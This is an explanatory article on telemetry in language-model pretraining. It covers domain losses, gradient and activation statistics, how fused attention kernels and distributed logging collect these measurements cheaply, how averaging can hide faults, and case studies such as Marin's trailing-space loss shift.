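# Online telemetry in language-model pretraining: losses by domain, activation statistics and what they reveal

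## What does a pretraining run record about itself?

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage in making a large language model. Developers start with a neural network whose weights are random, run it over billions or trillions of words of text, and adjust the weights a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. During training, which often takes weeks, the software logs measurements called telemetry: the size of the prediction error, the size of each correction to the weights and, in large runs, thousands of statistics from inside the network. Researchers can also study checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. They can take new measurements from a checkpoint long after training, but only for the moments at which the software saved one.

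Even a log with only one loss value and one gradient norm per update can get long. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of tiny bilingual models, uses 32 runs logged this way, with about 11.7 million records in all.

### Tokens, steps and loss

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. In each training step, the software feeds the language model a batch of many token sequences, then changes the weights once. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia family of models for the study of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives their batch size as 1,024 sequences of 2,049 tokens and their run length as 143,000 steps, or about two million tokens per step and 300 billion in total. Current runs are much longer. Marin, an open project that publishes its training logs and its mistakes, trained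 an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 12 trillion tokens, in batches that grew from about 4 million to about 17 million tokens.

At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and the logged figure is the average over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

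Loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A token that the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token at one percent has a loss of 4.6. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that is 10.8 nats, so most runs begin near such a value.

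Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.5 nats is a perplexity of about 12, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among twelve tokens. Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte text collection of the same name, gives 0.29335 GPT-2 tokens per byte for the collection, so a loss of 2.5 nats per token there is about 1.06 bits per byte. Bits per byte isn't quite neutral between tokenizers, though many researchers treat it as if it were. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that, among untrained models, it favours a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens on English web text. This matters little within a single run, because the tokenizer stays the same and so loss and bits per byte rise and fall together on any given text.

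Training loss comes from the batch that the network is about to learn from. Some batches are harder than others, which is enough to make the curve jitter. Validation loss comes from a fixed set of documents outside the training data, so an easy batch cannot explain a drop in it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that a small validation set used during the training of OLMo 3, an open model, holds 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, Reddit, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

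### Learning rate, gradient and update

After each batch, the software computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change with each weight. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update, which is scaled by the learning rate. Developers schedule the learning rate to climb from near zero during warm-up, stay high for a time, and then decay. In its first phase, Marin held the rate at a peak of 0.001 but let it decay for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, and later for 2,000 in every 20,000, to test how good the model was when the updates became small.

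The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries. If it exceeds a threshold, commonly 1, the software scales the gradient down, which is called clipping. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) uses the norm before clipping because clipping would hide spikes. A high norm doesn't necessarily mean a large change to the network. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its usual size, so scaling every gradient by nearly the same factor has little effect on the update. In the 32 runs of *Does the Mixer Matter?*, at least 98.7% of the norms after warm-up were above the threshold, yet every run finished without a non-finite value.

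The update norm, the length of the actual change to the weights, is the better measure of how far the network moved. Developers often divide it by the weight norm, the length of the weight vector. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists this update-to-weight ratio as learning rate times gradient norm over weight norm, but that formula is exact only for plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, the software has to measure the change directly. The weight norm is also worth logging. In the 70-billion-parameter run that *K2-V2* (2025) describes, it stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015. The developers suspected that the updates had become too small for the numerical precision and that learning had stalled.

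A seed is the number that starts the random generator, and it fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data. Van der Wal and colleagues extended Pythia to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Developers almost never repeat a large run with a second seed, because that would double the cost.

### One token on its way through the network

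Suppose a model has to predict what follows "The capital of France is". It first looks up the token "is" in a table to get a vector, its embedding, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After each layer, the software can log the length of the summed vector and its largest coordinates. Some coordinates, called outlier features, are far larger than the rest across many tokens. Occasionally, a single value on a few tokens, called a massive activation, is orders of magnitude above the median.

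A normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size before each block of a layer. The stream can therefore grow from layer to layer while the inputs to the blocks do not, which is one reason to measure both.

Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each of several attention heads multiplies the vector for "is" by one matrix to get a query, and the vectors of all tokens so far by another to get their keys. The score between a query and a key is the attention logit:

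sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d

where d is the number of coordinates in a head. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into weights that add up to one, and the head adds a correspondingly weighted mix of the earlier tokens to the stream. A useful head might put most of its weight on "France". Here the natural measurements are the largest attention logit and the attention entropy, −Σ a ln a over the weights a. The entropy is zero when one token gets everything and 6.9 nats when a thousand tokens share the weight evenly.

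The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a wide matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the width of the residual stream. The sizes of the intermediate values, called neuron activations, are easy to record. A mixture-of-experts model has many such blocks in parallel, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the software can also count how many tokens each expert receives.

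After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into output logits, one score for each vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If z is the correct token's score and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, the loss is ln Z − z. Adding ten to every logit raises both terms by ten and leaves the loss unchanged. The output logits can therefore drift far together without affecting the loss curve, but developers can detect the drift directly by recording ln Z. Many also add a small penalty, called z-loss, to keep Z near one.

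Other measurements, such as effective rank, require the vectors of many tokens at once. Effective rank measures how many directions the variance of those vectors is spread across. Recording all this in full at every step would slow the run, so the log usually holds only maxima, averages and samples.

### Three explanations for a move in a curve

A jump or bend in one of these curves can have three kinds of cause. The first is a structural change, meaning a lasting change in what the network computes. This may be a developmental change, in which the network acquires a mechanism or skill such as copying from earlier text, or a structural fault, which is a lasting degradation in part of the network. The second is optimization noise, a temporary fluctuation from batch sampling, step size or rounding that has no lasting effect on what the network computes. The third is an outside cause, meaning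 a change in the schedule, data or measurement rather than in the network's mechanisms.

When the Marin team lengthened the decay phases of its run, validation loss fell on most text that resembled the training data but rose markedly on Reddit, Twitter and 4chan text. The team found that the test texts in the affected domains ended in a space, which the training texts did not, and that the longer decay led the model to give those final spaces a lower probability. The rise therefore came from the decay schedule and the format of the test texts, rather than from a decline in how well the model predicted informal language.

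A later side run had a problem that looked less dramatic but was worse. As the learning rate decayed from 0.00017 towards 0.000017, the training loss began to rise slowly. Neither resetting the optimizer nor removing weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights, helped. The team found that the output matrix was growing out of control only after logging the norms of individual parts of the model. A z-loss penalty stopped the rise. The fault was structural, but the low learning rate exposed it, which shows that a schedule and a fault can act together.

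### Tests that separate them

Four questions help to tell the explanations apart. The entries below are what one would expect in a clean case.

| Question | Optimization noise | Outside cause | Developmental change | Structural fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the move persist? | No | As long as the cause does | Yes | Yes, until repair |
| Does it recur across seeds? | Not at the same step | Yes, if the runs share the cause | Yes, at a similar step | Often not |
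| Does it survive a new schedule or data order? | No | It moves with the cause | Yes, perhaps earlier or later | Gentler settings may prevent it |
| Does it match a mechanism or behaviour? | No | It matches an entry in the schedule, data or test set | A new skill or circuit | A damaged part |

The easiest test of a loss spike is how long it lasts, since this needs no information from outside the run. The monitoring system in *K2-V2* raises an alarm only if the lowest loss in a window of recent steps is above one threshold and the highest is above a second, more severe one. The first condition ensures that the loss has not recovered even briefly. Narrow spikes are ignored, while wide ones trigger a return to an earlier checkpoint, partly because the developers had seen them hurt performance on later tasks. A loss curve that comes back down therefore doesn't prove that the network was unharmed.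 Persistence also cannot rule out an outside cause, as Marin's trailing spaces show.

A change that recurs across random seeds is more strongly supported as part of a model's development. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size begin to score above chance on test questions at around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens. Earlier work had found that induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, form at a similar point, 2.5 billion tokens. A fault can be real without recurring across seeds. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had loss spikes and ended with clearly lower scores, while the other eight were unaffected. Weight statistics in those two runs diverged from the rest long before the scores did, but the researchers could not reliably predict the final result until at least step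 120,000 of 143,000, too late to save much of the training.

A single run gives a more reliable estimate of some quantities than of others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The average gain on downstream tasks from a first stage of synthetic data was between 1.7 and 1.9 points each time, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Agreement between seeds also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. It found that the predictions converge sharply, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again, though small models never fully reconverge. The models agree on frequent words sooner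 than on rare ones.

Repeating a run with a new seed reshuffles the data but usually keeps the same learning-rate schedule, which leaves a gap in much of the evidence. In the PolyPythias runs, internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when warm-up ended, and then more slowly as the learning rate decayed. All ten seeds used the same schedule, so their agreement cannot show whether the timing came from the network or from the schedule. Separating the two would require a run with a different warm-up.

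Coincidence in time is weak evidence that a particular mechanism moved a curve. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that the early transitions may be too uniform across seeds to tie them to particular circuits, and they suggest experiments that intervene in training. Marin's use of z-loss was such an intervention. The team acted on the suspected part, and the curve responded. Other movements remain unexplained, such as the gradient norm in *K2-V2*, which peaked in the middle of the run and then fell. Such norms more often rise towards the end, and the developers left the reason to future work. With thousands of curves, some will also jump by chance.

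### Why people watch

The most pressing reason to record telemetry is to save a failing run. Most of the loss spikes in *K2-V2* occurred in the first 40% of training. When a severe spike hit at around step 464,000, the software detected it, restarted the job from an earlier checkpoint and alerted the staff.

Developers also monitor runs to decide whether to change the training data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes this in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Every 500 steps, a dashboard showed loss and gradient norm beside scores for the target subject and general code quality. If code quality declined steadily, the developers could pause the run, inspect recent data or change the mixture. Loss can mislead, though. In short experiments at Marin, adding text from sources with a reputation for quality lowered the loss on similar validation text but did not improve task performance until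 the team also added data in a question-and-answer style.

The remaining reason is to notice new abilities that appear between checkpoints. Marin kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps, or every 84 billion tokens in its first phase. A transition like the one in Pythia at two billion tokens would have ended before the first one. The loss may not reveal such a transition either. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that loss and gradient norm fall almost steadily while the effective rank of the representations drops, expands two- to threefold and contracts again. Accuracy on factual questions improves mainly during the contraction. They measured this on saved checkpoints, and the link to ability is a correlation. The initial drop also coincides with learning-rate warm-up, which may have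 caused it.

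## How are the measurements taken without slowing the run?

Each measurement adds time to the run, first while a GPU computes the number and then while the software combines it with the matching numbers from every other GPU. Computing the number takes little time when the training step already produces the quantity. The time needed to combine the numbers depends mostly on how many separate messages the GPUs exchange, and with thousands of GPUs it can be as long as the training step itself.

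### What each signal costs

| Cost | Signals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly free | Loss by domain, gradient norm, weight norm | Training already produces the losses, gradients and weights, so only a sum remains |
| Cheap if sampled | Mean, variance and maximum of activations; tokens per expert | The values exist for a moment in GPU memory, and the software has to summarize them before they disappear |
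| Expensive | Full attention maps, spectra of large matrices | The software has to compute or store something that training never needs |

To measure loss by domain, the software labels every token with its source and adds up the token losses separately for each label. Each GPU should send sums and token counts rather than averages. Suppose one GPU processes 900 tokens of code with an average loss of 1 nat, and another processes 100 tokens of code with an average loss of 3 nats. The average loss over all 1,000 tokens is 1.2 nats, but averaging the two GPUs' averages gives 2.

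*Motif 3* (2026), a report by Motif Technologies on a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, describes a loss computation that averages correctly across GPUs. A kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, returns the summed loss, and the software divides it by the number of valid tokens across all GPUs. The kernel processes the tokens in chunks so that it never holds all the output logits at once. With a vocabulary of about 220,000 entries, they would fill more than 13 gigabytes for each microbatch, one of the portions into which a GPU divides its share of the batch. This design makes some telemetry harder to collect. The single sum combines all domains, so a developer who wants the loss for each domain needs the kernel to return one loss per token or one sum per domain. Statistics on the output logits must also be computed inside the kernel.

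Logging the gradient norm adds almost no time, because gradient clipping already computes it. Each GPU sums the squares of its own gradient entries, and the software adds those sums and takes the square root. Counts, maxima and minima can also be combined exactly across GPUs. The same is true of the mean and variance of activations if each GPU keeps a count, a sum and a sum of squares. For a median, the software has to collect the values themselves or a histogram, because the median of the GPUs' medians can differ from the median of all the values.

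The statistics for each expert are small enough to collect, but Motif's model has 384 routed experts in each of 51 layers, or 19,584 in all. The developers measure them only at some steps, and then only on the last microbatch. To find experts that duplicate each other, they average each expert's output over its tokens and then compare the averages, which leaves 73,536 pairs to compare per layer. Sampling makes the count of tokens sent to each expert noisier. If an expert receives 100 tokens in a typical sample, chance will often move that count by about ten, and by more if neighbouring tokens tend to go to the same expert.

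Spectra are harder. The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, use spectra to follow changes in the product of an attention head's query and key matrices. At a size of 4,000, the direct calculation took 3.6 seconds on one Ascend 910B chip. Their shortcut relies on the fact that the change is a product ABᵀ of two tall, narrow matrices. Each can be factored into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns, Q, and a small square matrix, R, so that

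ABᵀ = Q_A (R_A R_Bᵀ) Q_Bᵀ

The large product has the same nonzero singular values as the small matrix in the middle. For a head with 128 coordinates, that matrix has at most 256 rows and columns. Using the small matrix, the calculation took 0.12 seconds, with a relative error of about two parts in ten million, but at a size of 100 it was slower than the direct method. A thousand heads at 0.12 seconds each would still occupy one chip for two minutes. That is practical every few hundred steps, especially if many chips share the work, but not at every step.

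### Why fused attention hides its scores

Developers watch the largest attention logit for signs of runaway growth, but the usual attention software never stores the logits. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, one head has about 8.4 million logits, one for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. Writing them all to the GPU's main memory and reading them back would be slow. FlashAttention, the most widely used family of attention kernels, instead combines the steps of attention into one. It computes a block of logits at a time in the small, fast memory on the chip, uses them and discards them.

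The softmax appears to need all the scores of a row at once, since it divides by the sum of their exponentials. The kernel gets around this by keeping a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ for each query. When a new block of scores s arrives, it updates them:

m′ = max(m, largest s in the block)

ℓ′ = ℓ · exp(m − m′) + Σ exp(s − m′)

The kernel subtracts the running maximum, m, so that the exponentials cannot overflow, and it rescales its partial output by the same factor as ℓ. After the last block, m is the largest score in that query's row. The number developers want is therefore already in the chip's memory, but the standard kernel doesn't return it.

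Motif's developers changed the forward kernel of FlashAttention-4 to return each head's maximum attention logit. At the end, the kernel takes the largest of the head's row maxima, which adds negligible work. The software then takes the maximum over microbatches and over the GPUs that process different data. It takes a complete reading every 10 steps, which is 4,240 numbers for 80 query heads in each of 53 layers. If a head's maximum is above 100 during the main part of pretraining, the optimizer scales down that head's query and key weights, a procedure called QK-Clip.

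Huang and colleagues consider both kernel changes and recomputation of the scores unacceptable in a large run. *Motif 3* shows that kernel changes can be acceptable, at least for a team that can maintain its own kernel. The objection to recomputation is stronger, because it adds computation in every layer that grows with the square of the sequence length. The maximum score also doesn't give the attention entropy. To measure that, the kernel would have to keep another running sum, of each score times its exponential.

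A third option is to measure on separate text. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) reports logit statistics recorded periodically on a subset of the data set aside for this purpose. If the text stays the same, batch sampling cannot explain a change in the curve. But a small subset may lack the rare text that produces the most extreme logits in training, so it is better for following a trend than for catching the largest value.

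### Getting the numbers off the GPUs

The standard way to combine numbers from many GPUs is an all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes a value and receives the combined result. The operation can't finish until the slowest GPU has contributed. For a single number, starting and coordinating the operation takes most of the time, so thousands of small all-reduces take far longer than one all-reduce over the same numbers.

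The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection reduced logging time for a 501-billion-parameter model. At about 6,000 GPUs, combining each metric in a separate operation took about 15 seconds per step. Logging only every 100 steps reduced the average to about 150 milliseconds per step, but the curves lost too much time resolution. The developers then packed the metrics into continuous blocks of memory and combined each block in one operation. That took about a second, so they could log every 10 steps at an average of about 100 milliseconds per step.

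StepFun, a Chinese developer, combines its metrics on a separate server rather than in the training loop. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a run on 4,096 GPUs that generated nearly 6 million metric messages per iteration, or about 1,460 per GPU. Combining them inside the loop would have added several seconds to each iteration, roughly doubling its length. Instead, each GPU process sends its local metrics to the server and continues training without waiting for a result. The server stores the messages until every GPU process has signalled the end of the iteration, then combines them and writes the results to a database. One group of server processes receives messages while another combines them, so a burst of messages doesn't delay the calculation.

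The remaining overhead is about 100 milliseconds per iteration. If an iteration takes five seconds, that is 2% of the run time, or the work of about 80 of the 4,096 GPUs.

Asynchronous collection works for numbers used afterwards by people or alarms, but not for those the training step itself uses, such as the gradient norm for clipping or the logit maxima for QK-Clip. The GPUs have to synchronize those values before they can continue, which is a good reason to keep such signals few.

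Software can also shrink the data before sending it. In *ARGUS*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with timings of operations on each GPU, which help to find slow hardware rather than faults in the model. They report that conventional detailed profilers slow training by 5% to 30%, and that their own system slows it by less than 2%. The system compresses the raw events from each GPU at each step from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes. For 10,000 GPUs, this reduces the data per step from 100 gigabytes to 27 megabytes.

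### What averaging destroys

Combining the numbers makes them manageable but can hide the change a developer is looking for. If all 128 experts in a layer have an output norm of 1 and one expert's norm grows tenfold, the mean rises to (127 + 10) ÷ 128, or about 1.07. That 7% rise could easily pass for ordinary drift, but the ratio of the largest norm to the median goes from 1 to 10.

| Change among 128 experts | Mean norm | Maximum ÷ median | Minimum ÷ median |
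|---|---|---|---|
| One grows tenfold | Up 7% | 10 | 1 |
| One falls to zero | Down 0.8% | 1 | 0 |
| All grow tenfold | Up 900% | 1 | 1 |

*Step 3.5 Flash* recommends both ratios, after StepFun found that one or two experts in a layer could grow out of control while the training loss barely moved. The ratios are not enough by themselves, because they stay at 1 when everything grows together, as the last row of the table shows. A log therefore needs to include a typical value as well as an extreme one. Something close to this happened in Motif's run. The developers penalized extreme outputs of the feed-forward blocks, and the isolated outliers disappeared, but the growth spread over more channels and the overall size of the outputs kept rising.

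Averaging over layers dilutes the signal again. If the layer with the runaway expert is one of 51, its 7% rise becomes a 0.14% rise in the average. Changes in opposite directions can cancel entirely. Motif's software therefore records a table with a row of metrics for each layer, plus the minimum and maximum over all layers. The minimum and maximum can trigger an alarm, and the table shows which layer set it off.

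Averaging a metric over GPUs can hide a faulty machine. If one of 4,096 GPUs has ten times the normal value, the mean rises by only 0.2%. Taking the maximum would reveal the value, but not which GPU it came from unless the software also keeps a label. *Agora* (2026) describes pretraining partly on machines supplied by outside contributors, where identifying the source matters more than in a single data centre. Each machine labels its metrics with its role, its stage in the model and its identity, so the operators can trace a curve to one machine even after a restart. The metrics include gradient statistics, memory use and bandwidth. They go through Prometheus, a separate monitoring system, because the network's shared coordination table cannot handle their volume.

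Averaging over steps or sampling only some of them can hide a short event. A tenfold spike that lasts one step raises a 100-step average by only 9%. Reading the value every tenth step records the spike at full height if it falls on a sampled step, but misses it nine times out of ten. Keeping a running maximum between readings captures the spike and requires storing one number per signal.

A maximum tends to grow with the number of values it is taken over. StepFun raised its batch size from 4,096 to 16,384 during the first 400 billion tokens. A maximum over all tokens in the batch would tend to rise during such a period even if the network stayed the same. A developer could check for this effect by taking the maximum over a fixed number of tokens.

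### What laboratories log, and how often

Teams log at different intervals. Loss and gradient norm take little enough compute to log at every step, as in the 32 small bilingual runs described earlier. StepFun collects internal statistics at every iteration and down to single microbatches, while Reflection logs them every 10 steps, and Motif logs attention logits at that same interval. Teams also choose different signals. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) lists the norms of weights and gradients, several statistics of the AdamW optimizer, and the mean and variance of the residual stream at each layer.

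Developers often have to add their own code to an open framework to collect the more detailed signals. StepFun's training software builds on PyTorch and Megatron-LM, both open source, but its engineers wrote the metrics server and the communication system behind it. Motif had to extend an attention kernel and has published a reference implementation. Two runs on similar software can therefore produce very different records, and a curve may be missing only because nobody wrote the code to collect the data.

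Some developers buy tools for storing and comparing these records. OpenAI (2025) announced on 3 December that it had signed a definitive agreement to acquire one supplier, Neptune. The two companies had already developed tools to compare thousands of runs and analyze metrics across layers. Neptune said in its press kit that the deal was subject to closing conditions, and did not disclose the price. According to Verdict, The Information cited unnamed sources who put the price at less than $400 million in stock, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for confirmation. Neptune planned to shut down its independent service by 5 March 2026 and offered customers tools to export their logs before then.

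## What does loss split by data domain show that the total loss hides?

Domain loss is the average next-token loss on text from one source, such as code or Wikipedia. Like the total loss, it can be measured on training batches or on held-out validation documents.

The total training loss is a weighted sum of the training domain losses:

L = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens from domain i. The shares are often very unequal. In Marin's first mixture, 92.6% of the data was filtered web text, 6.1% was code and 1.3% was mathematical and scientific text. If the loss on code rose by 0.1 nats, the total would rise by only 0.006 nats, and a fall of 0.007 nats in the loss on web text would cancel that rise. The loss on mathematical and scientific text could rise by half a nat and raise the total by less than 0.007 nats.

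The total loss can also change when every domain loss stays the same. Suppose code has a loss of 1 nat and web text a loss of 2.5. Raising the share of code from 5% to 15% lowers the total by 0.15 nats, even though the model is no better at predicting either kind of text. After any change to the mixture, developers therefore have to compare the domain losses or recompute the total with fixed weights.

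Software often packs short documents from several sources into one sequence, so it must label individual tokens by source rather than whole sequences. *DomainPilot* (2026) describes one such system for fine-tuning and reports that the whole procedure reduces training speed by less than 1%.

When a run repeats its data, training loss and held-out loss on the same domain can diverge. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes mixing about 300 million tokens each of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs into the 200-billion-token pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. At a 5% share, the model saw each specialist text about 33 times. Held-out loss kept improving, and the general text seemed to limit memorization. When the researchers then fine-tuned on the specialist text alone, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes while training loss continued to fall. If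 a run repeats a small source many times, a falling training loss may therefore partly reflect memorization, and held-out loss is needed to tell how much.

### Paloma and its controls

For held-out text, Marin used a large part of *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark. It covers 546 domains of English text and code from 16 existing datasets. *Paloma* defines domains by metadata, so a domain can be one subreddit, one programming language or one academic field. Its validation and test texts together contain about 124 million tokens.

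The benchmark comes with five controls:

- Remove training documents that contain a paragraph of the test text.
- Train every model on the data in the same order.
- Choose the sample size so that each domain's loss is about equally precise.
- Use one tokenizer, or bits per byte where that is impossible.
- Compute the loss in the same way each time, one document at a time.

Fixing the tokenizer and the data order matters when researchers compare models. Within a single run, removing leaked test text from the training data, the sample size and the test format matter more. The researchers did not apply this removal to code, where lines are short and often recur, so loss on code may fall partly because the model has already seen some of the test text.

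Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on different collections, for about 150 billion tokens each. The one trained only on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 (a loss of 12.9 nats) on papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints. On peS2o, another collection of academic papers, its perplexity was 14 (2.6 nats). Guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model did worse than chance on the arXiv text. That text contains a lot of LaTeX, the markup in which many scientists write, and web-page cleaning tends to remove it. The gap between the two collections is a poor measure of how much science the model had learned.

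A single domain like this can distort an average. If a model has a perplexity of 10 on six domains and 391,171 on a seventh, the mean perplexity is about 55,900, which is far from the value for any domain. Averaging the losses and then taking the exponential gives 45. Paloma's macro average is a mean of perplexities, chosen to weight every domain equally, so it is good for detecting that something is badly wrong in some domain but poor for following a trend.

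Losses split by domain can also reveal trouble after the total loss looks normal. The model trained on RedPajama had elevated perplexity on many sources at its final checkpoint, dramatically so on some, such as tweets. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this checkpoint came just after a small loss spike, when the training loss had already recovered. This explanation is untested, and without a later checkpoint we cannot tell whether the domain losses would have recovered too.

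### How much noise a small domain has

The smaller a domain's share of the batch, the noisier its training loss. Suppose a batch contains 8,192 sequences and one source supplies 0.5% of them, or about 41 per step. Assume that the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats from one sequence to the next. The standard error of the domain loss at a single step is then

0.4 ÷ √41 ≈ 0.06 nats

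For the total loss, which averages all 8,192 sequences, it is only 0.004. The calculation counts sequences rather than tokens because tokens in the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict.

Averaging over n steps divides the error by √n. For a shift of 0.01 nats to reach three standard errors, the developer needs

n = (3 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 350 steps

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the level before the shift is known. If the developer has to estimate both levels from the noisy curve, each average needs about 700 steps. With 4,096 tokens per sequence, that is 23 billion tokens on each side of the shift. The developer also has to separate the shift from the ordinary fall in loss as the model improves.

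A fixed validation set measures the shift much more precisely. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) held out 500 sequences of 4,096 tokens per domain in *Sheared LLaMA*. With the same assumed spread of 0.4 nats, the standard error of the mean loss is 0.018 nats, still larger than the shift. But every evaluation uses the same documents, so a hard document raises the loss both before and after the shift, and its difficulty cancels in the difference. The remaining error depends on how much the change in loss varies between documents. If that spread is 0.05 nats, the standard error of the change is 0.05 ÷ √500, or about 0.002 nats, and two evaluations are enough to detect the shift.

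Each domain's sample still has to be large enough to detect small changes in loss. Magnusson and colleagues found that the variance of perplexity on samples of C4 falls in inverse proportion to the sample size, and they aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain to balance precision against compute. That is only about 24 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Under the assumptions above, the standard error of a change is then 0.01 nats, as large as the shift itself. A small change in one subreddit's loss is therefore weak evidence of a real shift unless similar subreddits change in the same direction.

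Using a fixed set also doesn't remove the jitter of the weights, which raises the loss on all documents while the learning rate is high. Marin estimated this effect by evaluating a moving average of recent weights alongside the current ones. On C4, the averaged weights had a consistently lower loss, by 0.015 bits per byte. If a token has about 4.4 bytes, that is 0.045 nats per token, several times the shift in the example. Comparisons of held-out loss are therefore safest between points in training with the same learning rate.

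### The trailing spaces at Marin

A fixed test set gives a smooth loss curve, so a shift caused by something outside the model can look like a real change in the model. The best documented example is from Marin, where loss on informal text rose because of a longer decay schedule and trailing spaces in the test texts.

At step 200,000, the team doubled the length of each decay phase because held-out losses seemed to be improving too slowly. The model still spent a tenth of its steps in decay. As the team had hoped, loss fell on C4, its multilingual counterpart mC4, another web collection called RefinedWeb, Wikipedia and academic papers. But it rose on other domains, including Reddit, Twitter, 4chan and a set of forums known as the manosphere.

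The affected domains all shared the trailing spaces, which the team's software had not stripped from the Paloma texts. The pattern therefore didn't establish that the model had become better at edited prose and worse at informal language, although it fit that obvious explanation well.

One token per document can shift the average loss. If the probability of the final space falls from 1% to 0.1%, the loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats. This raises the average by 0.12 nats in a post of 20 tokens, more than ten times the shift in the example above, but by only 0.001 nats in a document of 2,000 tokens. Short texts such as tweets are therefore especially sensitive to a mismatch at the end. A log of loss by token would have shown where the problem was.

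After the jump, the loss on most of the affected domains began to fall again. The team could have removed the jump from the curve by stripping the spaces.

The same run produced a second anomaly, which nobody has fully explained. In the first long decay, over a trillion tokens, the team switched most of the mixture to DCLM HQ, a selection of higher-quality web text, and added academic papers, mathematics and other curated sources. Loss on C4 rose substantially, yet the resulting model scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, better than two comparable open models. In the final decay, the team used a largely similar recipe but took its web text from Nemotron-CC, and loss on C4 fell substantially.

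Since the learning rate decayed in both cases, the schedule alone cannot explain why the losses moved in opposite directions. Marin hypothesizes that DCLM HQ differs from C4 in formatting more than Nemotron-CC does. That is plausible after the episode with the spaces, but the team did not test it. In the same group's later 32-billion-parameter run, the way the data was shuffled caused a shift in the loss.

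### Does a lower domain loss mean a new skill?

There is good evidence that models acquire abilities in a regular order, but much less that domain loss shows when they acquire them. Developers would like to use domain loss to track what a model can do, reading a fall in code loss as better programming and a sudden bend in the curve as a possible sign of a new ability.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) tested checkpoints of open models on 91 small tasks. They built 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple steps, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. They report using nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, although their main comparison includes a tenth. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint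 where it exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks across models.

The models learned the tasks in similar orders. When 80% accuracy counted as learning a task, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The models had trained on different data, including one mixture that leaned towards code, so a shared data order or schedule is an unlikely explanation. In 54 of 76 comparisons between a composite task and its parts, the composite appeared no earlier than its parts, as expected.

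The agreement depends on how one defines the arrival of a skill. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5. They point out that a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. Some tasks also have few questions. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so when a model crosses a threshold is partly luck. With roughly 20 checkpoints per model over as much as a trillion tokens, the study can establish the order in which skills arrive but not exactly when each one does.

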